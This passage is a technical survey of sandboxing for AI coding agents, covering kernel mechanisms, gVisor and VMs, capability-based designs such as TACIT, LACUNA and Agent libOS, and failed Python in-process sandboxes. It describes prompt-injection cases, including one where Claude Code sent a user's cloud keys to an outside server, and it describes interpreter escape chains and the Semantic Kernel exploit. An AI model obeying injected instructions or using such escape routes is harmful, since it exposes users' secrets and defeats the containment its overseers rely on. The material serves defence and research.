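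Landlock rules can only grant access. If one rule lets a script write to the whole project folder, another rule in the same set can't protect the `.git` folder inside it. Landlock also doesn't affect files that are already open. Since Linux 6.7 it has been able to restrict network connections by port number, but not by site.

### Namespaces and bubblewrap

A namespace gives a process its own version of a resource that processes normally share. In a new mount namespace, a process can have a different arrangement of folders. In a PID namespace, it can see only the processes in that namespace. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside.

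Setting up Linux namespaces normally requires an administrator, but a user namespace lets an ordinary user act as administrator inside it without gaining any rights outside. Cursor's *Run Modes*, the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, warns that commands in the editor's Linux sandbox report user ID 0, the administrator's number, for this reason. Some systems restrict user namespaces. On Ubuntu 24.04, the user may have to install an extra security profile before a sandbox can create them.

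Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, is a small program that creates the namespaces, assembles a new folder tree from the folders it is given, and then calls `execve` to start the program. On a typical Linux system, this would be enough for the sales script:

```sh
rm -f /home/alice/sales/summary.txt
touch /home/alice/sales/summary.txt

bwrap \
  --unshare-all --die-with-parent --new-session --clearenv \
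  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --dev /dev --proc /proc --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /home/alice/sales /home/alice/sales \
  --bind /home/alice/sales/summary.txt /home/alice/sales/summary.txt \
  --chdir /home/alice/sales \
  /usr/bin/python3 total.py
```

`--unshare-all` creates the new namespaces, including one for the network, so the script can't upload anything. `--clearenv` removes the environment variables, along with any access keys in them. `--new-session` separates the script from Alice's terminal, where it might otherwise be able to insert commands. Each `--ro-bind` makes a folder available for reading only, and `--bind` makes `summary.txt` writable.

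Alice's other documents don't exist in this tree. If the script tries to open one, it gets "no such file" rather than a permission error. The script can create files elsewhere in the tree, but they disappear when it ends.

The first two lines replace `summary.txt` with a new, empty file. If the old one had been a symbolic link to Alice's shell settings, `bwrap` could have made those settings writable. However, some programs save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one, which would fail here because `summary.txt` is a separate mount.

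An agent that runs many different commands needs looser restrictions. According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets commands read the whole file system and write to the project folders.

### Why starting another program doesn't help

Programs started by the script inherit all of these restrictions. If the sales script runs `wc` or a shell, the new process has the same folder tree and filters, and it also has no network. The user can therefore let the script start any program in `/usr`, a permission that would make Node.js's own checks almost useless.

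Native code is no way out either, because the rules are in the kernel's memory and apply to every system call from the process.

Enforcement by the kernel matters for coding agents because they mostly work by running other programs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives `git`, package managers and test runners as examples, all of which run under Codex's limits. A command like `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings specify, so it is hard to tell from its name what it will do, but the kernel applies its rules regardless of the name.

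A sandboxed process passes its restrictions on to the processes it starts, but not to programs already running outside the sandbox that accept its requests. For example, Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket, a local connection to the program that manages containers, effectively gives access to the whole machine. Its coding agent Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks such sockets.

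### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS has none of these Linux mechanisms. Apple's equivalent is Seatbelt, which checks operations in the kernel against a profile of rules. The command `sandbox-exec` starts a program under a profile, and the program's child processes inherit it. A basic profile for the sales script might be:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny network*)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (literal "/Users/alice/sales/summary.txt"))
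(deny file-read-data (subpath "/Users/alice"))
(allow file-read-data (subpath "/Users/alice/sales"))
```

When several rules match, the last one applies, so the script can read the sales folder but nothing else in Alice's home folder. The profile covers only files and the network. The script could still try to control other applications through Apple Events, the messages Mac programs use to send one another instructions. Claude Code blocks these by default because an application opened this way would run outside the sandbox.

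Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, though Chrome still depends on it. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026) explains why Cursor chose it anyway. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

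### Putting another kernel in between

Under seccomp, Landlock, namespaces and Seatbelt, hostile code still makes system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. A bug in that kernel could let the code escape. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, reduces this risk by giving the code a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary user-mode program.

When the sales script calls `openat` under gVisor, the call goes to gVisor's kernel. That kernel has its own code for paths, files, processes and network connections, so it can handle many calls by itself. When it needs something from the host's kernel, it makes system calls from a restricted set. According to Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, an attacker who escapes the container reaches only gVisor's kernel. The attacker would then need a second flaw to reach the host.

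gVisor has to imitate Linux closely enough for ordinary programs to work. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, compared it with ordinary containers on 74,379 programming tasks. Tencent uses tasks like these to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. The tasks covered more than a dozen programming languages.

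At first, 85.18% of the tasks succeeded under gVisor, against 86.78% in ordinary containers, partly because gVisor lacked `copy_file_range`, a system call for copying part of a file. After the engineers fixed this and other problems, gVisor's rate rose to 86.91%. This suggests that few programs now fail because of gVisor, but it doesn't show that gVisor is more reliable than Linux, because some of the tests passed or failed at random.

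A virtual machine goes further and gives the code a complete operating system. Most of that system's instructions run directly on the processor, in a mode that keeps its memory separate from the host's. When the sales script opens a file, the virtual machine's own kernel handles the call. When that kernel needs to read its disk, the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. To reach the host, hostile code would have to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the host features it uses or the processor.

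Conventional virtual machines imitate many kinds of hardware, and the code for each may have flaws. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, provides only a few simple devices, such as a disk and a network card, so its machines, known as microVMs, also start quickly. Tencent nevertheless chose gVisor, partly because it can run inside an ordinary rented virtual machine. Tan and colleagues say microVMs need a physical host, which costs more.

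### Why supporters prefer this layer

The kernel has a smaller interface to defend than a language runtime. Linux has a few hundred system calls, while a language's standard modules and popular packages contain many thousands of functions. *Running Untrusted Python Code* quotes the developer of pysandbox, an abandoned sandbox inside CPython. He concluded that the code responsible for security has to be small enough to audit, but in pysandbox that code was the whole core of Python. Two folders of Python 3.4 alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C.

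The argument that the kernel has a small interface is weaker than it sounds, because the Linux kernel behind that interface is much larger than CPython. The argument works best for gVisor and microVMs, which keep hostile code away from most of the host's kernel, or for a seccomp filter strict enough to block most calls.

Enforcement by the kernel also works the same way for every language. The `bwrap` command above would confine the JavaScript version of the sales script if the command's last line started Node.js instead. Nobody would have to examine the functions in pandas one by one.

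Another advantage is that attackers have tested these mechanisms for years. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that skilled attackers were targeting gVisor and seccomp long before AI agents existed. Anthropic uses both and says they have been dependable, while its own network proxy failed. This is one company's account of its own products, and it supports the kernel mechanisms more than the sandboxes as a whole, since most agents that use the internet also need a proxy.

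Finally, the kernel's rules don't depend on anyone judging what the code is for. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The setup steps included an instruction to read the user's Amazon cloud keys and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Since the instruction came from the user, the model had little reason to suspect it. A sandbox that hid the keys or blocked the server would have stopped the theft regardless of the model's judgment.

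### How coding agents combine the mechanisms

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt on macOS, but they differ on Linux and in other defaults. The table gives their documented settings for shell commands, as of May 2026 for Codex and October 2026 for the other two.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms on Linux | Bubblewrap, optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and seccomp, with bubblewrap as a fallback |
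| Is the sandbox on at first? | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode |
| Where can commands write? | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder and temporary folders |
| What is read-only inside the project? | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, Git hooks and settings | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Most of Cursor's settings, `.vscode`, Git hooks and settings |
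| Which sites can commands reach? | None until the user approves them | None | A built-in list of package sites and developer services, plus the user's own list |

The read-only files are ones that another program will later run or take instructions from. Git hooks, for example, are scripts that Git runs automatically. If a sandboxed command could write one, Git might run it outside the sandbox the next time the user made a commit.

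The agents restrict reading much less. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost any file on the computer by default, including files that contain access keys, so Anthropic tells users to block those files themselves. Cursor's default is similar. Since 1 October 2026, Cursor has offered a stricter mode in which the agent has to ask before reading files outside the project.

Cursor also lets users list files in the project that the agent shouldn't read. On macOS, Seatbelt can check each path as a command uses it. On Linux, seccomp doesn't have the path, so Cursor has to find all the listed files beforehand and cover them with unreadable copies. Haugland and colleagues say this is the slowest part of the Linux sandbox.

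Agents often need some of the internet, for example to install a package. Claude Code handles this on Linux as follows:

1. The command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection.
2. Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` direct programs to a relay, which passes their requests to a proxy outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the name of the requested site with lists of allowed and denied sites. If the site is on neither list, Claude Code usually asks the user or a second model to decide.
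4. The proxy looks up the site's numeric address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to the user's own machine or certain other local addresses.

The proxy gets the site's name, which a check on the `connect` system call wouldn't have. But it works only for programs that use the environment variables. Most database drivers don't, so they can't connect even to an allowed site. The proxy also doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so a command with access to a large site such as GitHub could send private data there.

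Codex has a proxy too, but it is off by default. If a user turns on network access without the proxy, commands can connect to anything, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

All three agents can run sandboxed commands without asking for approval, and ask mainly when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Codex asks the user by default, but can send the request to a second AI agent instead. Cursor's recommended mode uses a classifier, a small model that labels the action as safe or unsafe, and the user may make the final decision. In Claude Code, who reviews the request depends on the mode the user has chosen.

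A model has to recognise when the sandbox has caused a failure. In Cursor's tests, agents often repeated the failed command without requesting more access. Haugland and colleagues changed the tool's output to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to suggest asking for permission. Agents then recovered much better. The host program can thus supply the detail that the kernel's error messages lack.

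Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but a rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Users can change both settings, and an organisation that relies on the sandbox probably should.

### Confining the whole agent or only its code

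Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The tools that read and edit files run outside it, as do local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. If a user blocks a file in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't read it, but Claude Code's file-reading tool still can unless the user adds a separate rule. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, virtual machine or similar sandbox to confine everything.

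Red Hat, which is developing a sandbox for agents with NVIDIA, studied more than 20 products and found three designs:

- **The whole agent is in the sandbox.** Red Hat recommends this for developers' laptops, where the agent could otherwise reach the user's access keys.
- **A platform runs the agent and sends its commands to disposable sandboxes.** The keys stay with the platform, which adds them to network requests as they leave.
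- **The agent runs normally and only the code it writes is in a sandbox.** This is easy to add to an existing agent, but the agent's own process keeps all its access.

The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely in a virtual machine with access to one folder that the user had chosen. No part of the agent ran outside, so it couldn't make an exception to these limits even if it followed injected instructions. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept the virtual machine only for running the agent's code, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the code.

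An agent needs a key to contact its model, so confining the whole agent can put that key inside the sandbox, where hostile code can steal it. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal Codex's credentials if a user runs Codex with full access inside a container. The remedy is to keep the real key outside the sandbox. When Cursor runs in one of Docker's sandboxes, a proxy on the host can manage its login. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to approved sites.

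With that problem solved, confining the whole agent is safer, because it also covers mistakes in the agent's tools. The file-copying flaw in Semantic Kernel, for example, was in the agent's own process. If the whole agent had been running in a virtual machine, the malicious script would have landed in that machine's startup folder instead of the user's.

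## The case for giving code functions instead of modules

The sales script only has to add up one column of one file, but under its `bwrap` command it can still read everything in the sales folder and start any program in `/usr`. Like most of the restrictions described so far, the command starts with a program that has its user's authority and takes some of it away. In object-capability security, code instead starts with no access, and the host program gives it only the few functions its task requires.

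### Object capabilities

An object capability is a capability that is an ordinary value in a program, such as an object that can write to one file. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn and from Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*.

Miller's thesis lists four ways an object can come to hold a reference to another. It had the reference from the start, it created the other object, its own creator gave it the reference, or a third object that held references to both passed it the reference. Looking up a name in a table that all code can read isn't one of them, so a system limited to these four ways excludes the ambient authority behind Python's `open`, which accepts any file name. A developer can therefore trace the references that a piece of code holds or could receive to work out the most it could do.

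### The sales script with two functions

Suppose the host program gives the model's code two host functions, meaning functions that run outside the sandbox but that code inside can call. The model then only has to write this:

```python
rows = read_sales()
total = sum(float(row['amount']) for row in rows)
save_summary(f'Total: {total}\n')
```

The developer writes the functions themselves in advance:

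```python
import csv, os

FOLDER = '/home/alice/sales/'

def read_sales():
    with open(FOLDER + 'sales.csv', newline='') as source:
        return list(csv.DictReader(source))

def save_summary(text):
    if len(text) > 1000:
        raise ValueError('summary too long')
    with open(FOLDER + 'summary.new', 'x') as target:
        target.write(text)
    os.replace(FOLDER + 'summary.new', FOLDER + 'summary.txt')
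```

Neither function takes a path. If injected text contains an instruction to read a password file, the model has no function to call with that file's name. The code also can't change `sales.csv`, delete anything, start `wc` or contact a server. The developer didn't have to think of these actions and forbid them.

The symbolic link from the earlier example does no harm here either. If `summary.txt` is a link to Alice's shell settings, `os.replace` replaces the link and leaves the settings alone. The mode `'x'` makes `open` fail if `summary.new` already exists, so a link planted there can't redirect the write.

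The code can still save the wrong total, copy some sales figures into the summary or run forever. The host needs separate limits on time and memory.

This assumes that the code can access only the functions it is given. In ordinary CPython it could access much more, because a Python function holds a reference to the global names of the module that defined it. Code that receives `read_sales` in the same interpreter could follow that reference to `os`. The host therefore needs an environment in which code can call a function but can't inspect its internals.

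### Environments that start empty

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and many other programs can run. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and no instruction for making system calls. It can reach the outside only through its imports, which are functions that the host supplies when it loads the module. For the sales task, the host could supply just two functions. To save the summary, the module would pass the host the text's position and length in the module's memory, and the host would copy the text out.

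Most existing programs expect files and a clock, so WASI defines a standard set of imports that provide them. The host opens folders beforehand and gives the program a descriptor for each. To open a file, the program must supply one of these descriptors and a path relative to that folder, and the WASI runtime is supposed to refuse paths that lead outside it. If the host provides no folders, the program can't open any files. Developers can also compile a Python interpreter to WebAssembly and run a model's code inside it, although hostile code has escaped from some such setups.

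Hardened JavaScript, also called SES, lets a host program create empty environments inside a single JavaScript process. The host first calls `lockdown()`, which freezes the built-in objects that all scripts share, such as `Array`, so that one script can't change how they work for another. It then creates a `Compartment`, which has JavaScript's harmless built-ins and whatever names the host adds. Code in the compartment has no `process`, `require` or `fetch` by default.

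In Node's `vm` contexts, scripts can reach the `Function` constructor through host objects. `lockdown()` also disables that constructor and gives each compartment its own version, which runs code with access only to that compartment's names. The host should freeze every function it passes to a compartment.

Cloudflare, a company that runs its customers' code on its own servers, uses isolates, which are separate instances of the V8 engine. Many isolates can share one process. In September 2025, Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, described how Cloudflare applies them to agents:

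1. The host program fetches the list of tools from each MCP server and converts it into a set of TypeScript functions.
2. The model sees these definitions and a single tool, which runs code.
3. Each piece of code runs in a new isolate, where the usual functions for network access only raise errors.
4. When the code calls one of the TypeScript functions, the call goes to the host program, which adds the access key and forwards the request to the MCP server.
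5. The host gives the model whatever the code printed.

Cloudflare calls the objects that carry these calls bindings, though they aren't the compiled bindings found inside Node.js. Varda and Pai prefer them to a network filter because a filter's rules are a guess at which traffic a task needs, and the model has to write code without being told what the filter will block. With a binding, the code can call exactly the functions listed in the definitions. Varda and Pai also point out that the code can't leak an access key because it never receives one, which holds as long as no tool returns a key in its results.

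Cloudflare's later post *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* includes a short program that gives an agent's code one binding, for a chat room, and blocks its internet access. According to VentureBeat, Cloudflare acknowledges that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. The company says it has added a second sandbox around V8 and installs V8's security fixes within hours. Its documentation still labels Code Mode experimental and advises caution in production.

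Monty, from the Python tools company Pydantic, is a small Python interpreter written in Rust to run code that language models write. It supports only part of Python, and code can reach files or the network only through functions that the developer supplies. When the code calls one, Monty pauses and passes the function's name and arguments to the host program, which controls what the call returns. Zhao and colleagues object that interpreters like this enforce their limits only while the code runs, so a script can still stop with its work half done.

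### Tracking capabilities in types

Granting functions one at a time also leaves the risk that some are harmful in combination. An agent may need `read_sales` to get the figures and `send_email` to tell the team that the report is ready, but code with access to both can email the figures to an outsider.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, address this with types. A type describes what kind of value something is, such as a number or a function that takes text. Scala 3, the language they use, has an experimental feature called capture checking, which adds to a value's type the capabilities that the value can use:

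```scala
String -> Double            // takes text, returns a number, uses no capabilities
String ->{summary} Unit     // takes text, returns nothing, may use summary
```

A function of the first type can't write to a file or contact a server, because that would require a capability. The compiler can therefore stop private data from leaking. In TACIT, the researchers' system, the host wraps private text in a container called `Classified`. Agent code can process the contents only by passing the container a function that uses no capabilities, and the result stays in a container too. If the code passes in a function that emails the text, the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. If the code prints the container, the model gets `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the text.

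Capture checking also limits how long code can keep a capability. TACIT can give code access to a folder for the length of one block, and the compiler rejects any attempt to store that access and use it afterwards. Agent code must also use Scala's safe mode, which bans features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as unchecked type conversions. Some checks still happen while the program is running. For example, TACIT refuses a request for a path outside the folder at that stage.

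The researchers tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with ten prompt injections each, and added 11 tasks in which the user tried to get the secrets. Two models went through all 131 trials twice, once with the `Classified` container and once without it. Neither model leaked a secret with the container. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

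Most of that difference comes from the 11 malicious requests. Claude resisted all 120 injections even without the container, so those trials provide little evidence of what the types add for a well-trained model. The protection also covers only files that somebody has marked as classified.

Writing typed Scala didn't noticeably hurt the agents' performance. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

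Odersky and colleagues list three limits of TACIT. It can't check whether the code's answer is right. It doesn't stop code from leaking information through its timing, for example by running longer when a secret begins with a certain letter. And it can't control an external program once the code has started it, so they recommend a short list of permitted commands and another sandbox.

The theory behind capture checking is still developing. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) lets a type refer to whole kinds of capability, so that a function can exclude a kind without naming every member. Its proof of type safety has been checked by computer, but it covers a mathematical model of the language and not the compiler itself. Capture checking adds modestly to compile time, taking less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library in *What's in the Box* (2025).

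### LACUNA

TACIT receives code from an agent that runs elsewhere. LACUNA, by an overlapping group of researchers, puts the model's code inside the host program. A developer writes a call such as `agent[Double]("add up the amounts in rows")` at the point where the program needs a number. When the program reaches that call:

1. LACUNA sends the model the task, the expected type, the surrounding source code and a list of the variables and functions available there.
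2. The model writes Scala code to produce the value.
3. LACUNA inserts this code in place of the call and runs the ordinary Scala compiler on the result.
4. If the compiler finds an error, LACUNA sends the error messages to the model, which tries again up to a set limit.
5. If the compiler finds none, the code runs and the program continues with the number.

The names available at the call are the code's permissions. If the developer hasn't made `saveSummary` available there, code that uses it doesn't compile. The model's code may contain further `agent` calls, and LACUNA checks the code written for each one the same way.

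The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole, so a rejected attempt changes nothing. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. Its code subtracts the 50 but returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100, whereas Python would have done the subtraction before detecting the mistake. Code that compiles can still fail halfway, for instance if a server doesn't respond.

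With capture checking switched on, LACUNA can also use `Classified` containers for private text. The function that processes the text can contain an `agent` call to a trusted model on the user's own computer. That model can read a contract and write code to suit it, while the online model that planned the job never receives the text. The developer also needs safe mode, because otherwise the code could start an external program without holding any capability.

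The researchers first ran about 400 test cases without a model, pairing host programs with correct and faulty code, and the compiler handled all of them as intended. They then tried LACUNA on 830 difficult research questions. The best of three models answered 27.1% correctly, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of its code. They conclude that the checks did not reduce accuracy, but they did not run an ordinary agent on the same questions for comparison.

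The LACUNA paper compares LACUNA with ordinary tool calls on 392 customer service tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of them with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. The paper calls this "on par", which is hard to accept for a 14-point gap. TACIT's results on two parts of the same benchmark suggest that typed code alone doesn't cause the gap. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without, and the compiler rejected 89% of its code in one group of tasks.

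The researchers tested resistance to hostile instructions with AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the results of an agent's tools. Across two models and four kinds of work, attacks succeeded in eight of 1,898 trials with LACUNA and one of 1,898 with TACIT. Zhao and colleagues explain that types can't stop an injection from causing a model to misuse a function the task needs, and that a developer who exposes too many functions brings the old danger back. They also warn that LACUNA needs a language with static types and some way to track capabilities, so its guarantees don't carry over to the Python frameworks that most agents use.

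### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) keeps Python and makes the checks while the agent runs. It is a runtime for agents that can write new tools for themselves, install skills and start other agents. An agent may learn to ask for more in these ways, but the runtime's main rule is that none of them may increase what the agent is authorised to do.

Each agent in Agent libOS has its own process record with its own rights. This isn't an operating system process, and many of them can share one Python program. When process *p* makes request *r*, the runtime allows it only if every line below is true:

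```
p is still active
p holds a capability that covers r
r is within the limits set for p's current task
policy allows r, or a person has approved it
p has enough of its budget left
r goes through one of the runtime's own typed operations
```

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. A person's approval, for example, doesn't help if the process lacks the capability. A process can pass its capabilities to a child process, but only with the same rights or narrower ones.

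Suppose Alice's agent has capabilities to read `sales.csv` and write `summary.txt`, and it writes itself a new tool in TypeScript. The tool runs in Deno, can't import any modules, and can access outside resources only through a function called `libos.syscall`. Despite its name, this function sends requests to Agent libOS, not to the kernel. If the tool tries to read a password file, the runtime denies the request because there is no capability for it, just as it would if the agent had made the request directly.

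These capabilities differ from Miller's in that they are records the runtime looks up for each process, and the tool still names the file it wants. But the design controls access much more finely than ordinary user accounts do, since two agents working for Alice can have different rights.

Agent libOS separately checks where data goes. It labels data by sensitivity and origin, and keeps a list of recipients and what each may receive. If a recipient's entry allows it, a person can approve one transfer of data more sensitive than that recipient may normally receive, but the approval covers only that exact data and recipient.

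Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, with no model involved, and compared it with simpler designs and with versions that lacked one protection:

| Version | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Tools called directly | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Tools that ask for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Fixed list of permitted tool categories | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
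| Without separation of agents' memory | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Without narrowing of copied agents' rights | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Without approval at each operation | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |

The full version also didn't refuse anything it should have allowed. But Zhang deliberately made the three simpler designs basic, and none is a real container or virtual machine, so the table doesn't compare Agent libOS with the kernel's mechanisms. The last row suggests that these tasks didn't really test the approval step.

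A real model then did four kinds of job three times each, including a refund in a customer portal that contained an injected instruction. All 12 runs were safe and completed the job. With so few runs, the true failure rate could still plausibly be one in five, and Zhang doesn't claim that the results apply to other models.

Agent libOS runs in an ordinary Python process, and Zhang doesn't claim that it is as strong as a kernel sandbox. Some MCP servers run as native programs with all of the user's authority, beyond the runtime's control. Zhang recommends containers or microVMs for such programs. The runtime also can't control what a trusted recipient does with data after receiving it.

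### Host functions as the new target

A host function usually runs with the host program's full authority, so a mistake in it can give hostile code the same authority even if the code never escapes the sandbox. Semantic Kernel's file-copying flaw was one such mistake. In the four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that checked file access had the same privileges as the code that handled untrusted input, whereas a kernel runs its checks in a separate mode.

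For example, a function that passes its arguments to the `git` command can be unsafe even if the developer blocks the options that look dangerous. Git also takes instructions from hooks, filters and configuration files, some of which start other programs or choose where data goes, and hostile code could use those instead.

Agent libOS therefore divides `git` into separate functions for specific operations, such as viewing changes, creating a branch or pushing to a server that the repository already uses. None of them accepts arbitrary arguments or web addresses. The runtime switches off hooks and refuses to continue if the repository's settings would start certain outside programs. Before a push, it checks the agent's right to use that server and the labels on the data. This is a lot of work for one program, and an agent with separate permission to run native programs could still start ordinary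 Git.

Most tasks need something much simpler. `save_summary` is six lines long and takes no path, so it can't have the flaws that Beber found in Anthropic's filesystem server. A reviewer can read all of it, whereas pandas is too large to read in full. The developer can also run the host functions in a separate process and use the kernel's rules to limit that process to the sales folder, so that a mistake in `save_summary` would put only that folder at risk.

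This reply gets weaker as the functions become more general. The example API that Varda and Pai generate from an MCP server includes a function that fetches any web address. Code can use it to send data to an outsider by putting the data in the address, even though the code's isolate has no network access. Carey, in a later post also called *Code Mode*, introduces an MCP server that covers Cloudflare's entire API. The agent's code has very few functions to call, but what it can do with them depends on the rights of the account behind the server.

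## Can hostile code be held inside the interpreter that runs it?

RestrictedPython, smolagents' executor and vm2 are in-process sandboxes, which run in the same operating system process as the host program they protect. Programmers have built such sandboxes for more than twenty years, and attackers have kept escaping them, usually for the same reason.

Almost every value in Python or JavaScript is an object, and objects hold references to other objects. In CPython, a script that starts with nothing but a number may be able to follow a chain like this:

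```
a number
  -> its class
  -> the class that all other classes descend from
  -> every class the interpreter has loaded
  -> a class that can load modules or start programs
```

The chain needs no import, and each step is a feature that debuggers and ordinary libraries use. vm2's documentation similarly attributes escapes from its sandbox to the many routes from one object to another in JavaScript, which make an airtight in-process sandbox extremely difficult to build. An attacker needs only one route that the sandbox's developer has failed to find and close.

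### The sandbox that Python withdrew

Python's standard library once included a sandbox. The `rexec` module ran untrusted code in what Python's *Restricted Execution* calls a "padded cell", and `Bastion` gave that code limited access to the host program's objects. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used both to run small programs from web pages.

The host program could replace any built-in function inside the cell, for example with a version of `open` that raised an error whenever the code tried to write. The interpreter treated code as restricted if the set of built-in functions among its global names wasn't the standard one. It then also hid certain attributes from the code, including the one that leads from a function to the global names of its module. The designers evidently knew that code could follow such attributes from one object to another, and they had blocked the paths they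 knew of.

Python 2.2 then introduced new-style classes, which let code treat built-in types much like user-defined classes. According to a reply in the mailing list thread *recec & Bastion*, a script could use `type()` to create new instances and so get around the read-only restriction on files. The change to the language had opened a path that the existing rules of `rexec` didn't cover.

Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, announced in January 2003 that he would disable the `rexec` and `Bastion` modules. He explained in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003) that the project didn't have the resources to fix them. He added that older versions of Python had security problems too, but that the holes in 2.2 were much bigger. Python 3 dropped `rexec`.

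### Why Stinner gave up on pysandbox

In 2010, a developer called Tav wrote a small Python sandbox and challenged the language's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Victor Stinner still thought the idea was promising, so he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox in June 2010. A chat bot on a French Python channel ran visitors' code in pysandbox, and most of them were trying to escape it.

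Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, describes several of the routes that people found and how he closed them:

| Route | Stinner's response |
|---|---|
| Changing the dictionary that holds the built-in functions | Block common operations, such as deleting a dictionary entry |
| Changing the same dictionary through its initialisation method | Block that method |
| Making `compile()` report a syntax error in another file, because the error message shows the faulty line | Block `compile()` |
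| Following the record of an error back to the host's functions and their global names | Block the attributes that link these records |

Attackers found the last two flaws in less than a day, during a security challenge in 2013. Stinner considered the `compile()` flaw proof that a sandbox inside CPython couldn't work. He had blocked `open`, but `compile()`, which turns text into code, could still reveal a file line by line, because Python reads source files to show lines from them in error messages. Removing those lines for everyone who uses Python wasn't an acceptable fix.

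Stinner also abandoned the project because the protections had made pysandbox almost useless. A script couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, and the host couldn't pass it arbitrary objects. He wrote that pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. He had begun moving untrusted code into a separate process, where limits on time and memory were easier to enforce, but the host then had to convert every object into a form it could send between processes. The ability to share live objects between host and script is one of the best arguments for restricting the language, but pysandbox's limits on passing objects weaken that argument, and each shared object is also a possible route to the host.

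Stinner advised putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, van Rossum (2013) thanked him for publishing the failure.

People kept trying to build such sandboxes, and in 2016 a programmer invited the same mailing list to break one that checked the syntax tree and replaced `getattr`, the function that reads attributes by name. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, got past it with a standard library function that copies attributes from one function to another. That function used the real `getattr` to read a forbidden attribute and stored the value on an object whose class the script had defined, so the script obtained the value without reading the forbidden attribute itself.

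### Three checks in Semantic Kernel

The flaw in Microsoft's hotel agent, CVE-2026-26030, shows how the same problem reached agent frameworks. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, Semantic Kernel built this line of Python and evaluated it for each record:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A quotation mark in the city name that the model supplied could end the text early and turn the rest into code. The framework's developers had foreseen this and added three checks, which Microsoft's researchers defeated with a single input:

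| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The filter had to be a lambda, a small function made of one expression, so it couldn't contain statements such as `import` | The attack was an expression, so it fitted inside a valid lambda |
| The filter couldn't use forbidden names such as `eval`, `open` and `__import__` | The list lacked four names that the attack used, including that of a class that loads Python's built-in modules |
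| The filter ran without Python's built-in functions | The attack began with an ordinary value and followed references from its class to the module loader |

The list of names had another gap, which the attack didn't need. The checker examined plain names and attributes, but not names written as text inside square brackets.

Microsoft's fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, allows only a few kinds of syntax tree node, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values. The filter can call only approved functions, and the only plain name it can use is the lambda's parameter, `x` in the example. Because a filter has to read attributes like `x.city`, the fix still includes a list of forbidden attributes. A gap in that list should matter less, since a filter that reached a dangerous class would have trouble calling it.

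This repair was possible because searching for hotels doesn't require a programming language. An agent that writes data analysis code needs loops, function calls and libraries, so the repaired filter would be of little use to it.

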